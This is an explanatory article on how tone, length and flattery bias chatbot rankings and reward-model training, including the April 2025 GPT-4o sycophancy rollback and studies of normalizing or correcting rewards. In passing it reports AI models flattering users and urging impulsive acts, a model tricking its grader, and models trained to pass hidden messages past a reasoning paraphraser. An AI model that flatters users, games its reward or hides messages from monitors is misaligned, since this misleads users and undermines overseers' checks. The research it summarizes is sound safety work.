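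Randomizing style would help measure the effects of length and tone. Arena could take an answer, have a model write a warmer version with the same content, and show each visitor one of the two at random. Random assignment would ensure that any difference in votes came from the rewrite, not from better models or better answers happening to be warmer. The same design could measure the effect of padding. If a very positive tone raises the win rate from 50 to 51 percent, Arena would need about 78,000 votes, split evenly between the two versions, for a good chance of detecting the effect. If it raises the rate to 54 percent, about 4,900 votes would be enough.

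Such a trial would need a rewriter that leaves the advice unchanged, which is hard to guarantee. Arena would also have to keep these votes out of the ranking, because a company should not gain or lose points for text its model did not write. Eight months after Li and colleagues announced their plan for randomized trials, Chen and colleagues still described Arena's analysis as observational.

Randomization is much less suitable for agreement. Changing "Yes, it is safe" to "No, throw it away" changes the substance of the answer, and the site's operators would have to give some visitors advice they knew to be dangerous. A trial can measure how many votes an answer gains by being friendly, but it can't establish whether friendliness should count.

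Fact checks add information that the votes do not contain. A fact check could lower the score of an answer that claims the reheated rice is safe, whatever the answer's tone and whether or not the user already believed the claim.

Votes alone seem to miss such errors. Arena found that nearly every company's models had become more popular with voters over time, but only OpenAI's leading models had also become steadily more accurate. However, in 24 percent of text comparisons neither answer contained a checkable claim, so only the votes count. Many personal questions probably fall into that group. If a user asks whether they were right to stop speaking to their sister, and a chatbot calmly takes their side without stating any checkable facts, it keeps all the votes it gains by agreeing.

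## What happens when a model is trained on scores with style removed?

A small preference for flattery may move a model by a few places on a leaderboard, but in training it can change how nearly every answer sounds. Suppose a chatbot flatters the user in one answer out of five, and a scorer rates its answers equally on substance but gives flattering ones slightly more credit. A developer has the chatbot write 16 answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n selection. The chosen answer will flatter the user 97 percent of the time, because at least one of the 16 answers is flattering that often and even a tiny bonus is enough to make a flattering answer win.

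*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes a reward model's score as the true value of an answer plus an error. The errors may be small on average across the answers used to build the reward model, but training moves the chatbot toward answers with large positive errors. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) cites two examples. Singhal and colleagues found that longer answers could account for much of the apparent improvement from training on human preferences, and Wen and colleagues found that such training can make incorrect answers more convincing.

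In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) estimated how 19 features of text affected the scores from one open-source reward model. They had GPT-4 Turbo label the features in a public collection of 160,800 pairs of dialogues, then regressed the scores on the labels. Eloquent text scored 0.81 points higher than other text, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. Positive sentiment also raised the score. When the researchers rewrote entries in a more positive tone, the model's scores often matched the preferences of the people who had compared the dialogues less closely.

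### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, four days after starting to release it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

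The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations before release, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no evaluation required for release measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. Users' approval had been part of both the reward and the final test, so the test was unlikely to reveal a fault in the reward.

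OpenAI described this as an early assessment and did not report an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. It also said ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse. The episode is therefore good evidence that users can like a sycophantic model, but weaker evidence that their ratings made it sycophantic.

Removing style from the scores would probably have solved only part of the problem. Users rate the answer they have read, including its compliments. OpenAI could have trained a reward model on those ratings and shown it plain rewrites of the answers, which would have stopped it from rewarding compliments in new answers. But encouragement to make an impulsive decision is part of a reply's substance, so it would remain in the rewrite and could still be rewarded.

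### What a normalized reward does

The effect of scoring rewrites during training can be calculated under one common assumption, which is that the developer also penalizes the model for departing from its starting point. Let $p_0(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$ to some question, and $p(y)$ the probability after training. As before, $N(y)$ is the rewritten answer, and $r$ is the reward model's score. Training then tries to maximize

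$$J(p) = \sum_y p(y)\, r(N(y)) \;-\; b \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

The first sum is the average score. The second, called the KL divergence, measures how much the trained model differs from the starting model, and $b$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that difference. *ODIN* (2024), a paper on length bias, gives the same objective for ordinary training, with the score of the original answer in place of $r(N(y))$.

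To find the best $p$, define

$$p^*(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\, e^{\,r(N(y))/b}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $r(N(y))$ and substituting the result into the objective gives

$$J(p) = b \ln Z - b \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{p^*(y)}$$

The last sum is again a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when $p = p^*$, so $p^*$ is the optimum.

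Now take two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, that the rewriter turns into the same text. They get the same score, so the exponential factors cancel:

$$\frac{p^*(y_1)}{p^*(y_2)} = \frac{p_0(y_1)}{p_0(y_2)}$$

Suppose $y_2$ is the advice to throw the rice away, and $y_1$ is the same advice with a compliment in front. Training may make this advice much more common, but it doesn't change how often the compliment comes with it. If one in five versions of the advice included the compliment before training, one in five will still include it afterward.

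The table compares this with other rewards. In each row, 20 percent of versions contain a compliment at the start, and the number shown is the percentage that do at the optimum.

| Effect of the compliment on the score | $b = 1$ | $b = 0.5$ | $b = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 point | 40 | 65 | 97 |
| Adds 0.1 points because the rewriter leaves traces of it | 22 | 23 | 29 |
| None (perfect normalization) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
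| Costs 1 point | 8 | 3 | 0.2 |

Perfect normalization stops training from rewarding flattery, but it does not remove the model's existing flattery. A developer who wants less flattery has to penalize it or start from a model that flatters less. Because the reward does not depend on tone, it also doesn't teach the model when a compliment would be welcome.

The overall amount of flattery can still change if flattery is more common in answers with good advice or in answers with bad advice. Suppose the starting model gives the right advice half the time, and compliments the user in 10 percent of its right answers and 30 percent of its wrong ones, or 20 percent overall. If training raises the share of right answers to 95 percent without changing those two rates, compliments fall to 11 percent of all answers. With the two rates reversed, they rise to 29 percent. A developer who measured only the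 total might wrongly conclude that the reward had penalized or encouraged flattery.

### When training departs from the calculation

In the table, raising the penalty $b$ keeps flattery closer to its starting level even when the scorer rewards it, but a higher $b$ also holds back useful changes. In a coding experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model learned to trick the program that graded its work, and did so in 49.8 percent of cases under one prompt. A stronger penalty of this kind suppressed the cheating, but the model's accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's. *ODIN* reports a similar result with length, where a larger penalty kept answers from growing too long but their quality scores also fell.

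*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some developers omit the penalty. All mixtures of equally scored versions then do equally well on the objective, so the result depends on the details of training. In a simplified model where every answer has its own adjustable parameter, the standard update changes each parameter in proportion to how common the answer is. If two versions both score above average, the more common one's share grows relative to the other's. Compliments would become rarer if they started in one answer out of five, but more common if they started in four out of five.

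Normalization also complicates GRPO, a widely used training method that has the model write a group of answers to the same question and compares their scores. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) studies judge models used this way with groups of eight and counts how often the scores in a group are tied. The model learns nothing from a group in which all eight scores are equal. Normalization will produce more of these groups when answers differ only in style. This is intended, but the developer still spends compute generating all eight answers.

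Groups with nearly tied scores can do more harm. The original form of GRPO subtracts the group's average score and divides by its standard deviation. If seven rewrites score 7.0 and the eighth scores 7.1 only because the rewriter phrased it better, the eighth gets an adjusted score of $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.6. It would get the same adjusted score if it had scored 10. Small inconsistencies in the rewriting can therefore affect training as much as real differences in substance. Versions of GRPO that only subtract the average avoid this problem.

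### Training a reward model to ignore wording

A developer can build the indifference into the reward model and avoid rewriting every answer during training. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, had Llama-3-70B paraphrase each answer in a set of human-rated conversations. They then trained a reward model to minimize the average of

$$\big(r(y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(y) - r(\tilde y)\big)^2$$

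where $s$ is the human rating, $\tilde y$ is the paraphrase and $\alpha$ is 10. The first term makes the scores match the ratings, and the second penalizes any difference between the scores of an answer and its paraphrase. If that difference reached zero, the calculation above would apply to the two versions.

They tested the resulting reward model on pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test for such models, before and after altering the text in 28 ways. The alterations included paraphrases, typing errors, extra quotation marks and changes to the layout of mathematical answers. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the reward model preferred the right answer.

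| Type of question | Ordinary training: original text | Ordinary training: altered text | Trained for equal scores: original text | Trained for equal scores: altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Hard chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The new training lowered accuracy on the original text by between 1.7 and 5.7 points. On altered text, accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points in three of the categories and fell by 2 in safety, possibly because the training data contained no examples specifically about safety. Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy on altered text is the better guide to quality, since a reward model can do well on the original pairs by learning quirks of the benchmark. For example, in the original mathematics pairs, a box always appeared around the right answer and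 never around the wrong one.

The method helped less with paraphrases than with other alterations, even though paraphrases were the only alteration used in training. With paraphrasing, the ordinary reward model lost 6.6 points on hard chat questions and the new one lost 6.4. On reasoning questions, the new model lost slightly more than the ordinary one, 5.5 points compared with 4.9. The gains in those two categories came from other alterations, so the training may have made the reward model less sensitive to surface changes in general without teaching it to recognize equivalent content.

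The new reward model also led to better answers. Wu and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers, and in a separate experiment trained a chatbot on the answers it picked. The new reward model's answers won up to 59 percent of comparisons with the ordinary one's. Llama-3-70B both wrote the paraphrases and judged these comparisons, so the result would be more convincing with human judges. Controlling for length made little difference.

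None of this trains a reward model to ignore flattery. A paraphrase of "What a thoughtful question" is still a compliment, so both versions would get any bonus the model gives for it. The same loss might teach the model to ignore flattery if $\tilde y$ were the answer with its compliments deleted.

### Separating length from quality

*ODIN* introduced an earlier method that gives the reward model two outputs, one for length and one for quality. During the reward model's training, the sum of the two must predict which answer people preferred. An extra term pushes the length output to correlate with the number of tokens and the quality output not to:

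$$\big|\rho(r_Q, L)\big| - \rho(r_L, L)$$

Here $r_Q$ and $r_L$ are the two outputs, $L$ is the length and $\rho$ is the correlation. The length output can then capture the part of people's preferences that length explains. The developer discards the length output and trains the chatbot on the quality output.

The researchers tried this on a 7-billion-parameter model with about 22,000 human comparisons. The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on new comparisons fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 percent.

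The reward model was still unfair to short answers, even with a correlation near zero. When people had preferred the longer answer, its scores matched their preference 82.4 percent of the time. When they had preferred the shorter one, its scores matched less than half the time (45.4 percent, up from 39.3 percent for an ordinary reward model). Useful content in the longer answers may justify some of the remaining gap.

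Eight college students compared chatbots' answers to 60 questions. Among chatbots that gave answers of similar length, they preferred those trained on the quality output to those trained with an ordinary reward model and a penalty for length. The advantage was larger for longer answers. Scores on four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same or rose slightly.

### Correcting a finished reward model

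Several methods correct an existing reward model without retraining it. *SteerRM* (2026) compares a reward model's internal activity on pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain text. It identifies the features that respond to markdown and suppresses them when the reward model scores new answers. The researchers suggest that the method could also work for politeness, given suitable pairs. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects for five biases at once, including length and the number of words an answer repeats from the question.

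Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, change only the last step, in which the reward model multiplies its internal state by a list of weights $w$ to get the score. For each attribute, such as length, confidence or sycophancy, they find a direction $C$ in which the internal state varies with that attribute. They then remove part of it from the weights:

$$w' = w - \lambda\, \frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\, C$$

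For a single attribute, this has the same effect on the score as the linear correction that Fein and colleagues apply to the internal state. The new parts are finding the directions, choosing a separate strength $\lambda$ for each, and selecting which corrections to use on each new set of answers. The selection doesn't require knowing which answers people preferred.

Combining several corrections raised the average accuracy of five reward models from 32.8 to 50.8 percent on a set of style conflicts from Chatbot Arena votes. This is a large gain, but guessing would achieve 50 percent.

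Liu and colleagues also trained two small chatbots with GRPO, using one of the reward models before and after correction. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the results. Lower scores are better for verbosity and sycophancy.

| Chatbot | Reward used in training | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
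| | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| | Corrected | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (before training) | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| | Corrected | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Qwen's verbosity results are close to what the calculation predicts. The original reward raised verbosity well above its starting level, and the corrected one left it almost unchanged. Llama's verbosity ended below its starting level, which a reward that merely ignored verbosity would not explain. The correction may have turned a bonus for verbosity into a small penalty, or Llama's better answers may have been less wordy from the start. Sycophancy changed in the same direction for both chatbots, but the changes are small and could be due to chance. Quality was higher with the corrected reward than with the original for Qwen, and practically the same for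 Llama.

### Penalizing praise directly

Developers can subtract points for flattery if they want to remove it and not just stop rewarding it. *IR$^3$* (2026) describes both options. One trains a model only on the part of the reward that reflects the intended goal, and the other also subtracts the part that the model had been exploiting. *IR$^3$* also proposes a penalty that grows when exploitation is above a set limit and shrinks when it is below.

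Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used written rules for this purpose when it trained Kimi K2 in 2025. For open-ended tasks such as creative writing, the model compared pairs of its own answers using a set of rubrics, and these comparisons provided the reward. One rule prohibits opening with a compliment to the user or the question. Another prohibits explaining why the answer is good or how well it meets the request. A broader criterion discourages excessive praise anywhere in the answer.

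Answer B would break both rules because it opens with a compliment and claims to be "thorough and complete". Neither rule covers whether the rice is safe, but Moonshot checked factual claims separately.

Moonshot acknowledges that its rubrics may favor answers that sound confident, even when a question is ambiguous. The rules against self-assessment, meant to stop the model from praising its own answers, also cover disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", and other criteria reward a single, decisive answer. Kimi K2 may therefore overstate its certainty and leave out warnings that users need.

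The rules don't seem to have made the model unpopular. In July 2025, after more than 3,000 votes, Kimi K2 ranked fifth on Chatbot Arena and first among open models. But Moonshot did not report a comparison with a version trained without the rules, so the effect of the rules on flattery and popularity is unknown.

More precise wording might avoid the side effect. *MetaRubric* (2026), another paper on training with rubrics, contains a grading prompt that requires correct substance rather than tone or headings. A separate prompt, for reference graders who check changes to the rubrics, includes an instruction not to reward "generic reassurance or unsupported certainty". On the rice question, a grader following that instruction could accept justified doubt, such as "may leave toxins", and still refuse credit for false confidence, such as "enjoy your rice with confidence".

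### Rewriting answers during training

No one seems to have published an experiment in which a chatbot was trained by rewriting its answers before a reward model scored them. The methods above change the reward model or the grading rules instead. This may be partly because each answer would need a rewrite and a meaning check as well as a score. For a group of eight answers, that is 24 steps instead of 8, or more if some rewrites fail the check.

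Rewriting answers before they are scored could remove praise, headings and padding together, instead of correcting for each bias separately, even when the developer can't inspect the reward model's internal workings. It would also give all answers the rewriting model's style, which should reduce the problem that Fein and colleagues found with reward models that favor or penalize the style of particular language models.

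The main risk is that the chatbot would learn to exploit the rewriter. If the rewriter sometimes corrects false advice before it is scored, training would not penalize the error. The chatbot might even learn to make the kinds of mistakes that the rewriter corrects most fully, or to write vague answers that the rewriter makes specific. In ordinary evaluation, these changes cause occasional scoring errors, but in training the chatbot would produce more of the answers whose scores they raise.

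The closest evidence comes from proposals to paraphrase a model's written reasoning, the text it produces before answering. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) explains that paraphrasing could disrupt hidden messages in the reasoning, but a model trained with the paraphraser might learn codes that survive it. It cites an experiment in which two language models were explicitly trained to get messages past a paraphraser and succeeded. A chatbot trained on rewritten answers would not be explicitly trained to do this, so the experiment shows only that such adaptation is possible.

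Training on these scores could also make answers harder to read. A badly organized answer gets the same score as a clear one if the rewriter interprets it correctly. An answer so muddled that the rewriter garbles it would lose points, so training still favors intelligible answers to some extent. But the rewriter is a language model and may correctly interpret text that a person would struggle to follow.

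A developer could make exploitation harder by switching between several rewriters during training and keeping another out as a test. If the chatbot's scores rose with the training rewriters but not with the one kept out, the chatbot would probably have adapted to those rewriters. The test would miss errors that all the rewriters correct. People would still need to check a sample of the original answers during training, since those are what users will read.

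## Does removing style also remove warmth that users need?

Suppose someone writes, "My mother died this morning. How do I register her death?" Two chatbots give the same correct instructions on where to go, which documents to bring and how soon to register the death. One of them begins, "I'm so sorry about your mother." A rewriter that removes social content deletes that sentence, and both answers get the same grade. Most people would probably call the answer with the condolence better, so removing it hides a real difference in quality.

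When someone asks why a few lines of code fail, deleting "I'm so sorry you're dealing with this" from the scored version of the answer loses nothing. The sentence doesn't help fix the code, and a programmer who reads it twenty times a day may come to resent it.

If normalization removes all style and social content from an answer before it is scored, condolences neither raise nor lower the score. Training on these scores would therefore not remove a chatbot's sympathy, but it could not teach sympathy either. A bereaved user also could not use a ranking based on these scores to find a chatbot that would respond kindly.

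### The same verdict in kinder words

Cheng and colleagues found that people rate an answer higher when it takes their side. To learn whether kindness has value of its own, researchers have to compare answers that give the same verdict. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) did this in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, using posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose posts whose top comment said the writer was in the wrong.

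The study focused on receptiveness, which means using language that shows a willingness to engage with another person's view, even while disagreeing with it. GPT-5.6 Terra was instructed to keep each comment's verdict and rewrote the comments using four techniques: hedging claims, pointing out common ground, acknowledging the other person's perspective, and phrasing things positively. In the rice example, a receptive correction might be, "I can see why you wouldn't want to waste it, but I think you should throw the rice away."

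A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, compared the verdicts before and after rewriting and found them unchanged in 97.9 percent of cases. This check was lenient because it counted a milder form of "you're in the wrong" as the same verdict. Hedging was one of the four techniques, so some rewrites may have been less certain as well as kinder.

The rewrites scored 1.5 standard deviations higher than the originals on a measure of receptiveness calibrated to human ratings. They also scored much higher on "social sycophancy", which counts how many of four signs a response shows: validating the user, giving advice indirectly, accepting the user's framing of the problem, and sounding more positive than a comparison response. After rewriting, nearly every comment counted as validating and as more positive, even though it still told the writer they were wrong. A developer who penalized these signs would discourage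 tactful disagreement along with flattery.

Isley and colleagues then asked 200 people to compare 50 comments by people and 50 answers by language models with their rewrites. Each participant judged five pairs. In the table, positive numbers favor the rewrite.

| Original written by | Difference in quality (7-point scale) | Which one the asker would listen to (−2 to +2) | Which commenter they would go to for advice (−2 to +2) |
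|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| A language model | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Sympathy for the person who asked does not explain the preference. Participants who agreed that this person was in the wrong liked the rewrites of human comments even more, by 1.66 points. Length doesn't explain it either, since the rewrites were on average within seven words of the originals.

The difference for human comments was probably large in large part because the comments were so harsh. One ends by telling a parent to grow up. The language models' answers were already courteous, and making them more receptive raised their quality rating by only about a tenth of a point. Across all the pairs, the preference for the rewrite on the listening question weakened by 0.35 points for each standard deviation of receptiveness in the original. So a score that ignores warmth probably misses the most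 when one answer is curt and the other is courteous, and little when both are courteous.

The participants predicted which advice people would listen to, but nobody measured whether anyone followed it. Isley and colleagues cite earlier research linking receptive wording to greater persuasiveness and less escalation of conflict, but most of it concerns arguments between people, often about politics. A grieving person or a worried patient is in a different position, so sympathy might help them more or less than these results suggest.

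### Do warmer models make more mistakes?

Users would be worse off with a condolence if it came with worse advice. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five language models on 1,617 conversations in which GPT-4o had rewritten the chatbot's replies to sound warmer. They told GPT-4o to preserve all factual details, but also to offer reassurance and write as if to a trusted friend. The full prompt is in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

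The warm models made more errors than the originals on all four tests. The increase was 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, and it rose to 11 when the user stated a wrong belief. It was largest, at 11.9 points, when the user mentioned feeling sad, and these users may have the most reason to want a warm reply.

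Any retraining can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues retrained three of the five models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. This is good evidence that warmth caused the damage, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways. Asking for warmth in a system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to a model, had smaller and less consistent effects than retraining for warmth.

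Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, attribute the drop in accuracy to the retraining itself. They drew nearly 16,000 conversations from the same public collection and trained one version of each model on the original replies. The table shows accuracy in percent before retraining, after training on the original replies, and after training on warm rewrites.

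| Model | Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Trivia (TriviaQA) | Medical exams (MedQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74 / 65 / 65 | 66 / 64 / 60 | 59 / 57 / 56 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82 / 73 / 76 | 54 / 49 / 45 | 66 / 63 / 62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73 / 70 / 71 | 49 / 35 / 44 | 68 / 58 / 59 |

In this experiment, training on the warm replies lowered the models' scores no more than training on the original ones did. Averaged over the nine cells, the drop was 5.9 points with the warm replies and 6.3 with the originals.

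The two studies may both be right about the models they tested. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold-style test only on larger models. Shi and colleagues used smaller models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and almost ten times as many conversations, so general damage from retraining could have hidden an effect of warmth. They also did not test these retrained models on messages that mention sadness, where Ibrahim and colleagues found the largest effect. The sycophancy test by Shi and colleagues could show little added harm, because the models already chose the sycophantic option more than 93 percent of the time before retraining.

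A second experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that indiscriminate warmth has a downside. They built a smaller training set that resembled the test questions and wrote two versions of the answers. One was warm throughout. The other matched its tone to the task: direct in mathematics, firm on questions that invite sycophancy, professional in medicine, and warm only for emotional support. They then measured the percentage of cases in which the models stayed honest under pressure.

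| Model | Before retraining | Warm everywhere | Tone matched to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50 | 27 | 42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31 | 22 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68 | 55 | 62 |

Training the models to be warm everywhere made all three less honest. Matching their tone to the task reduced honesty less, but two of the models were still less honest than they were originally. It also made them somewhat less empathetic than training for warmth everywhere, which scored highest in 17 of 18 comparisons across the three models and six automatic measures of empathy.

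A model can also offer emotional support in place of the help a user requested. When Shi and colleagues added emotional sentences to medical questions, the original Llama model's accuracy fell from 43 to 29 percent. The model sometimes directed the user to crisis services instead of answering.

### Deciding first and softening afterward

If warmth and accuracy conflicted by nature, no method could increase one without harming the other. Isley and colleagues found a method that comes close. They described each dispute to a model twice, once from the user's point of view and once as a neutral account in the third person. Their measure of deference is

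$$D = P(\text{user more at fault in the neutral version}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{equally at fault in both})$$

A value of 0.5 means that giving the model the user's side does not shift its verdicts in either direction on average. A value of 0.56 means the user's version got a more lenient verdict 12 percentage points more often than a harsher one.

Two ways of making models more receptive were tried. In the first, the model was told to answer receptively. In the second, it answered normally and then revised the wording without changing its verdict.

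| Model | No instruction | Told to be receptive | Answered first, then revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The instruction made both models more lenient toward the user. Revising afterward left their verdicts almost unchanged but raised receptiveness by 1.4 standard deviations for Claude and 2.1 for Gemini. So the conflict seems to come partly from choosing the advice and the tone in the same step. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest it may arise because people often soften the truth to be kind, and models learn from what people write.

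The measure covers only one kind of deference, in moral disputes. An average of 0.5 could also result from verdicts that shift in opposite directions and cancel out. Even so, the result is encouraging for normalization. A developer could train a model's judgment on scores that don't depend on warmth and add the warmth later, as long as the developer checks that adding it doesn't change the advice.

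### How much do users value style?

Votes on Chatbot Arena give a rough idea of what warmth is worth to people in general. Caoui estimated that the value an average user gets from chatbots rose by $37 to $53 a month between July 2024 and July 2025. More capable models account for about 60 percent of the increase. The rest, roughly $15 to $22 a month, comes from features of the answers themselves. The dollar figures depend on a survey estimate that the average American user got $98 of value a month in 2024.

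Little of that remainder is warmth. It covers formatting, readability, tone and length, and the average answer grew from 563 to 995 tokens between the two periods in the data. In Caoui's fuller regressions, making an answer longer by one standard deviation adds about 13 times as much value as changing its tone from neutral to positive. Caoui acknowledges that the value of length probably includes completeness and accuracy, which are substance rather than style. The $15 to $22 is therefore better read as an upper estimate of what style is worth on Arena than as the value of a friendly tone.

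Tastes in tone also differ widely. Caoui assumes that they follow a normal distribution, and in one of the fuller regressions the value users place on a positive tone has a mean of 0.054 and a standard deviation of 0.43. If those estimates are right, about 55 percent of users prefer a positive tone to a neutral one on a typical question, and 45 percent prefer neutral. The average is close to zero because these opposing preferences largely cancel out, so it doesn't show that users are indifferent to tone.

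The type of question matters too. Voters generally liked a positive tone, but on coding questions the effect was weak or slightly negative, which fits the example of the failing code. Tables helped most when people wanted information or practical guidance, but could count against an answer in writing tasks. However, preferences for formatting, readability and tone varied more between users than between questions, while preferences for intelligence and knowledge varied more between questions.

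Arena votes are poor evidence about what grieving users need. Only about 4 percent of the English-language comparisons were casual or personal conversations, and people testing two anonymous chatbots may seldom be in distress. The average value of a condolence across all votes could be close to zero even if it mattered a lot in the few conversations that called for one.

Users' attachment to a style can still affect a company's decisions. Caoui notes that OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after releasing the more capable GPT-5, because many users preferred the older model's manner.

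### Do scorers recognize the right style?

Leaving style in the score helps the bereaved user only if the scorer can tell when an answer suits the request. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 reward models for this ability. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote a request to suit each answer. For a question about armed robbery, for example, one request was for a precise legal definition and another was for an explanation suited to teenagers at a safety workshop.

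The best reward model chose the matching answer from the four 49.3 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. In comparisons between two answers, the highest accuracy was 70 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, one of the leading models, did best on chat, where it chose correctly from the four answers 56 percent of the time, and worst on reasoning tasks, at 42 percent.

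These requests stated or strongly implied the style the user wanted. Most people who have just lost a parent will not add "please be kind", so a scorer would have to infer that they want kindness. On the other hand, language models wrote both the requests and the answers, and some of the four answers may have suited a request almost equally well. Zhou and Li inspected a fifth of the tasks by hand to limit such problems. Warmth was not one of the five qualities they varied, so the results are only indirect evidence about it.

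They do weaken the objection to normalization. A reward model that often fails to recognize a requested style is unlikely to reward condolences only when they are appropriate. It may instead give a small bonus to warm wording everywhere, which training would then amplify. The best models do much better than chance, so removing style from the score discards some useful information, but it also removes many mistakes.

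### Is style noise or part of quality?

Treating style as noise makes the most sense when the evaluator wants to know what a model understands. A laboratory choosing a model to check proofs, for example, doesn't need it to be warm. Developers can also change a model's tone with a few lines in a system prompt, so a ranking that rewards the default tone may reward a tone that they will replace. However, Isley and colleagues found that such instructions can change a model's verdicts as well as its wording. An evaluator who assumes that tone is easy to adjust should therefore test the model with the adjusted tone.

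Others regard style as part of quality. Arena takes this position on clear formatting and prose, and people usually judge human professionals this way too. For example, a doctor who delivers a correct diagnosis with contempt has done the job badly. The comparisons by Isley and colleagues support this view. People thought advice with the same verdict was more likely to get through to someone when the wording was kinder. But approval alone is weak support, because people also favor answers that agree with them.

 

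A middle position is that the value of style depends on the use, and the evidence for it is fairly good. A positive tone gains little or nothing on coding questions, and models with a tone matched to the task stayed more honest than models that were warm everywhere. But Caoui's results suggest that two people asking the same thing often want different styles, so a workable rule would have to consider what each user has said and asked for, as well as the subject of the question. A user who writes "My mother died this morning" should get an acknowledgment that may not be needed for "How do I register a death?", which could come from a student or a novelist.

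### Who decides how much warmth counts?

Most of the practical proposals amount to choosing a weight. If $s$ is the score for substance and $m$ the score for manner, the total is

$$\text{score} = s + w\,m$$

Full normalization sets $w$ to zero. With a small positive $w$, the condolence would break a tie between two equally good answers, but a compliment would not make up for dangerous advice about rice. For training, though, even a small weight is safe only if a condolence to the programmer doesn't raise the manner score.

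An evaluator could score the plain rewrite for substance and the original answer for manner, and report both scores. *FIGS* also gives two scores, but it bases both on the original conversation. Its manner score depends on whether a reply acknowledges what the user shared, describes it accurately, and leaves personal decisions to the user. A reply would fail if it ignored the mother's death, or if it told the user that they must be traumatized when they had said nothing of the kind.

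The second score shows a drawback that the first does not. The researchers tested eight models with an ordinary system prompt and with one that put accuracy first. For four of the models, they also tried a prompt written to do well on both scores. The table gives failure rates, in percent, for two of those four.

| Model and type of failure | Ordinary prompt | Accuracy first | Both goals |
|---|---|---|---|
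| Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophancy | 64.4 | 7.4 | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash: manner | 5.5 | 41.8 | 0.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra: sycophancy | 27.4 | 3.1 | 8.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra: manner | 0.9 | 15.5 | 0.9 or less |

The accuracy prompt clearly reduced sycophancy the most, but in two out of five conversations it also made Gemini fail to respond properly to what users had shared. The prompt with both goals avoided nearly all of these failures but left more sycophancy. Its advantage may be smaller elsewhere, because the researchers tuned it by hand against the same rules they used for scoring.

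Manner is also hard to measure. Shi and colleagues tested how often automatic measures of empathy matched people's judgments of which of two responses was more empathetic. GPT-4o matched them 78 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 80 percent. An older warmth score, based on whether text resembles the language of close relationships, matched them only 31 percent of the time, so sounding like a friend is evidently different from responding to someone's situation. Ibrahim and colleagues appear to have used the same score to track warmth during training, although they also had people confirm that the trained models sounded warmer.

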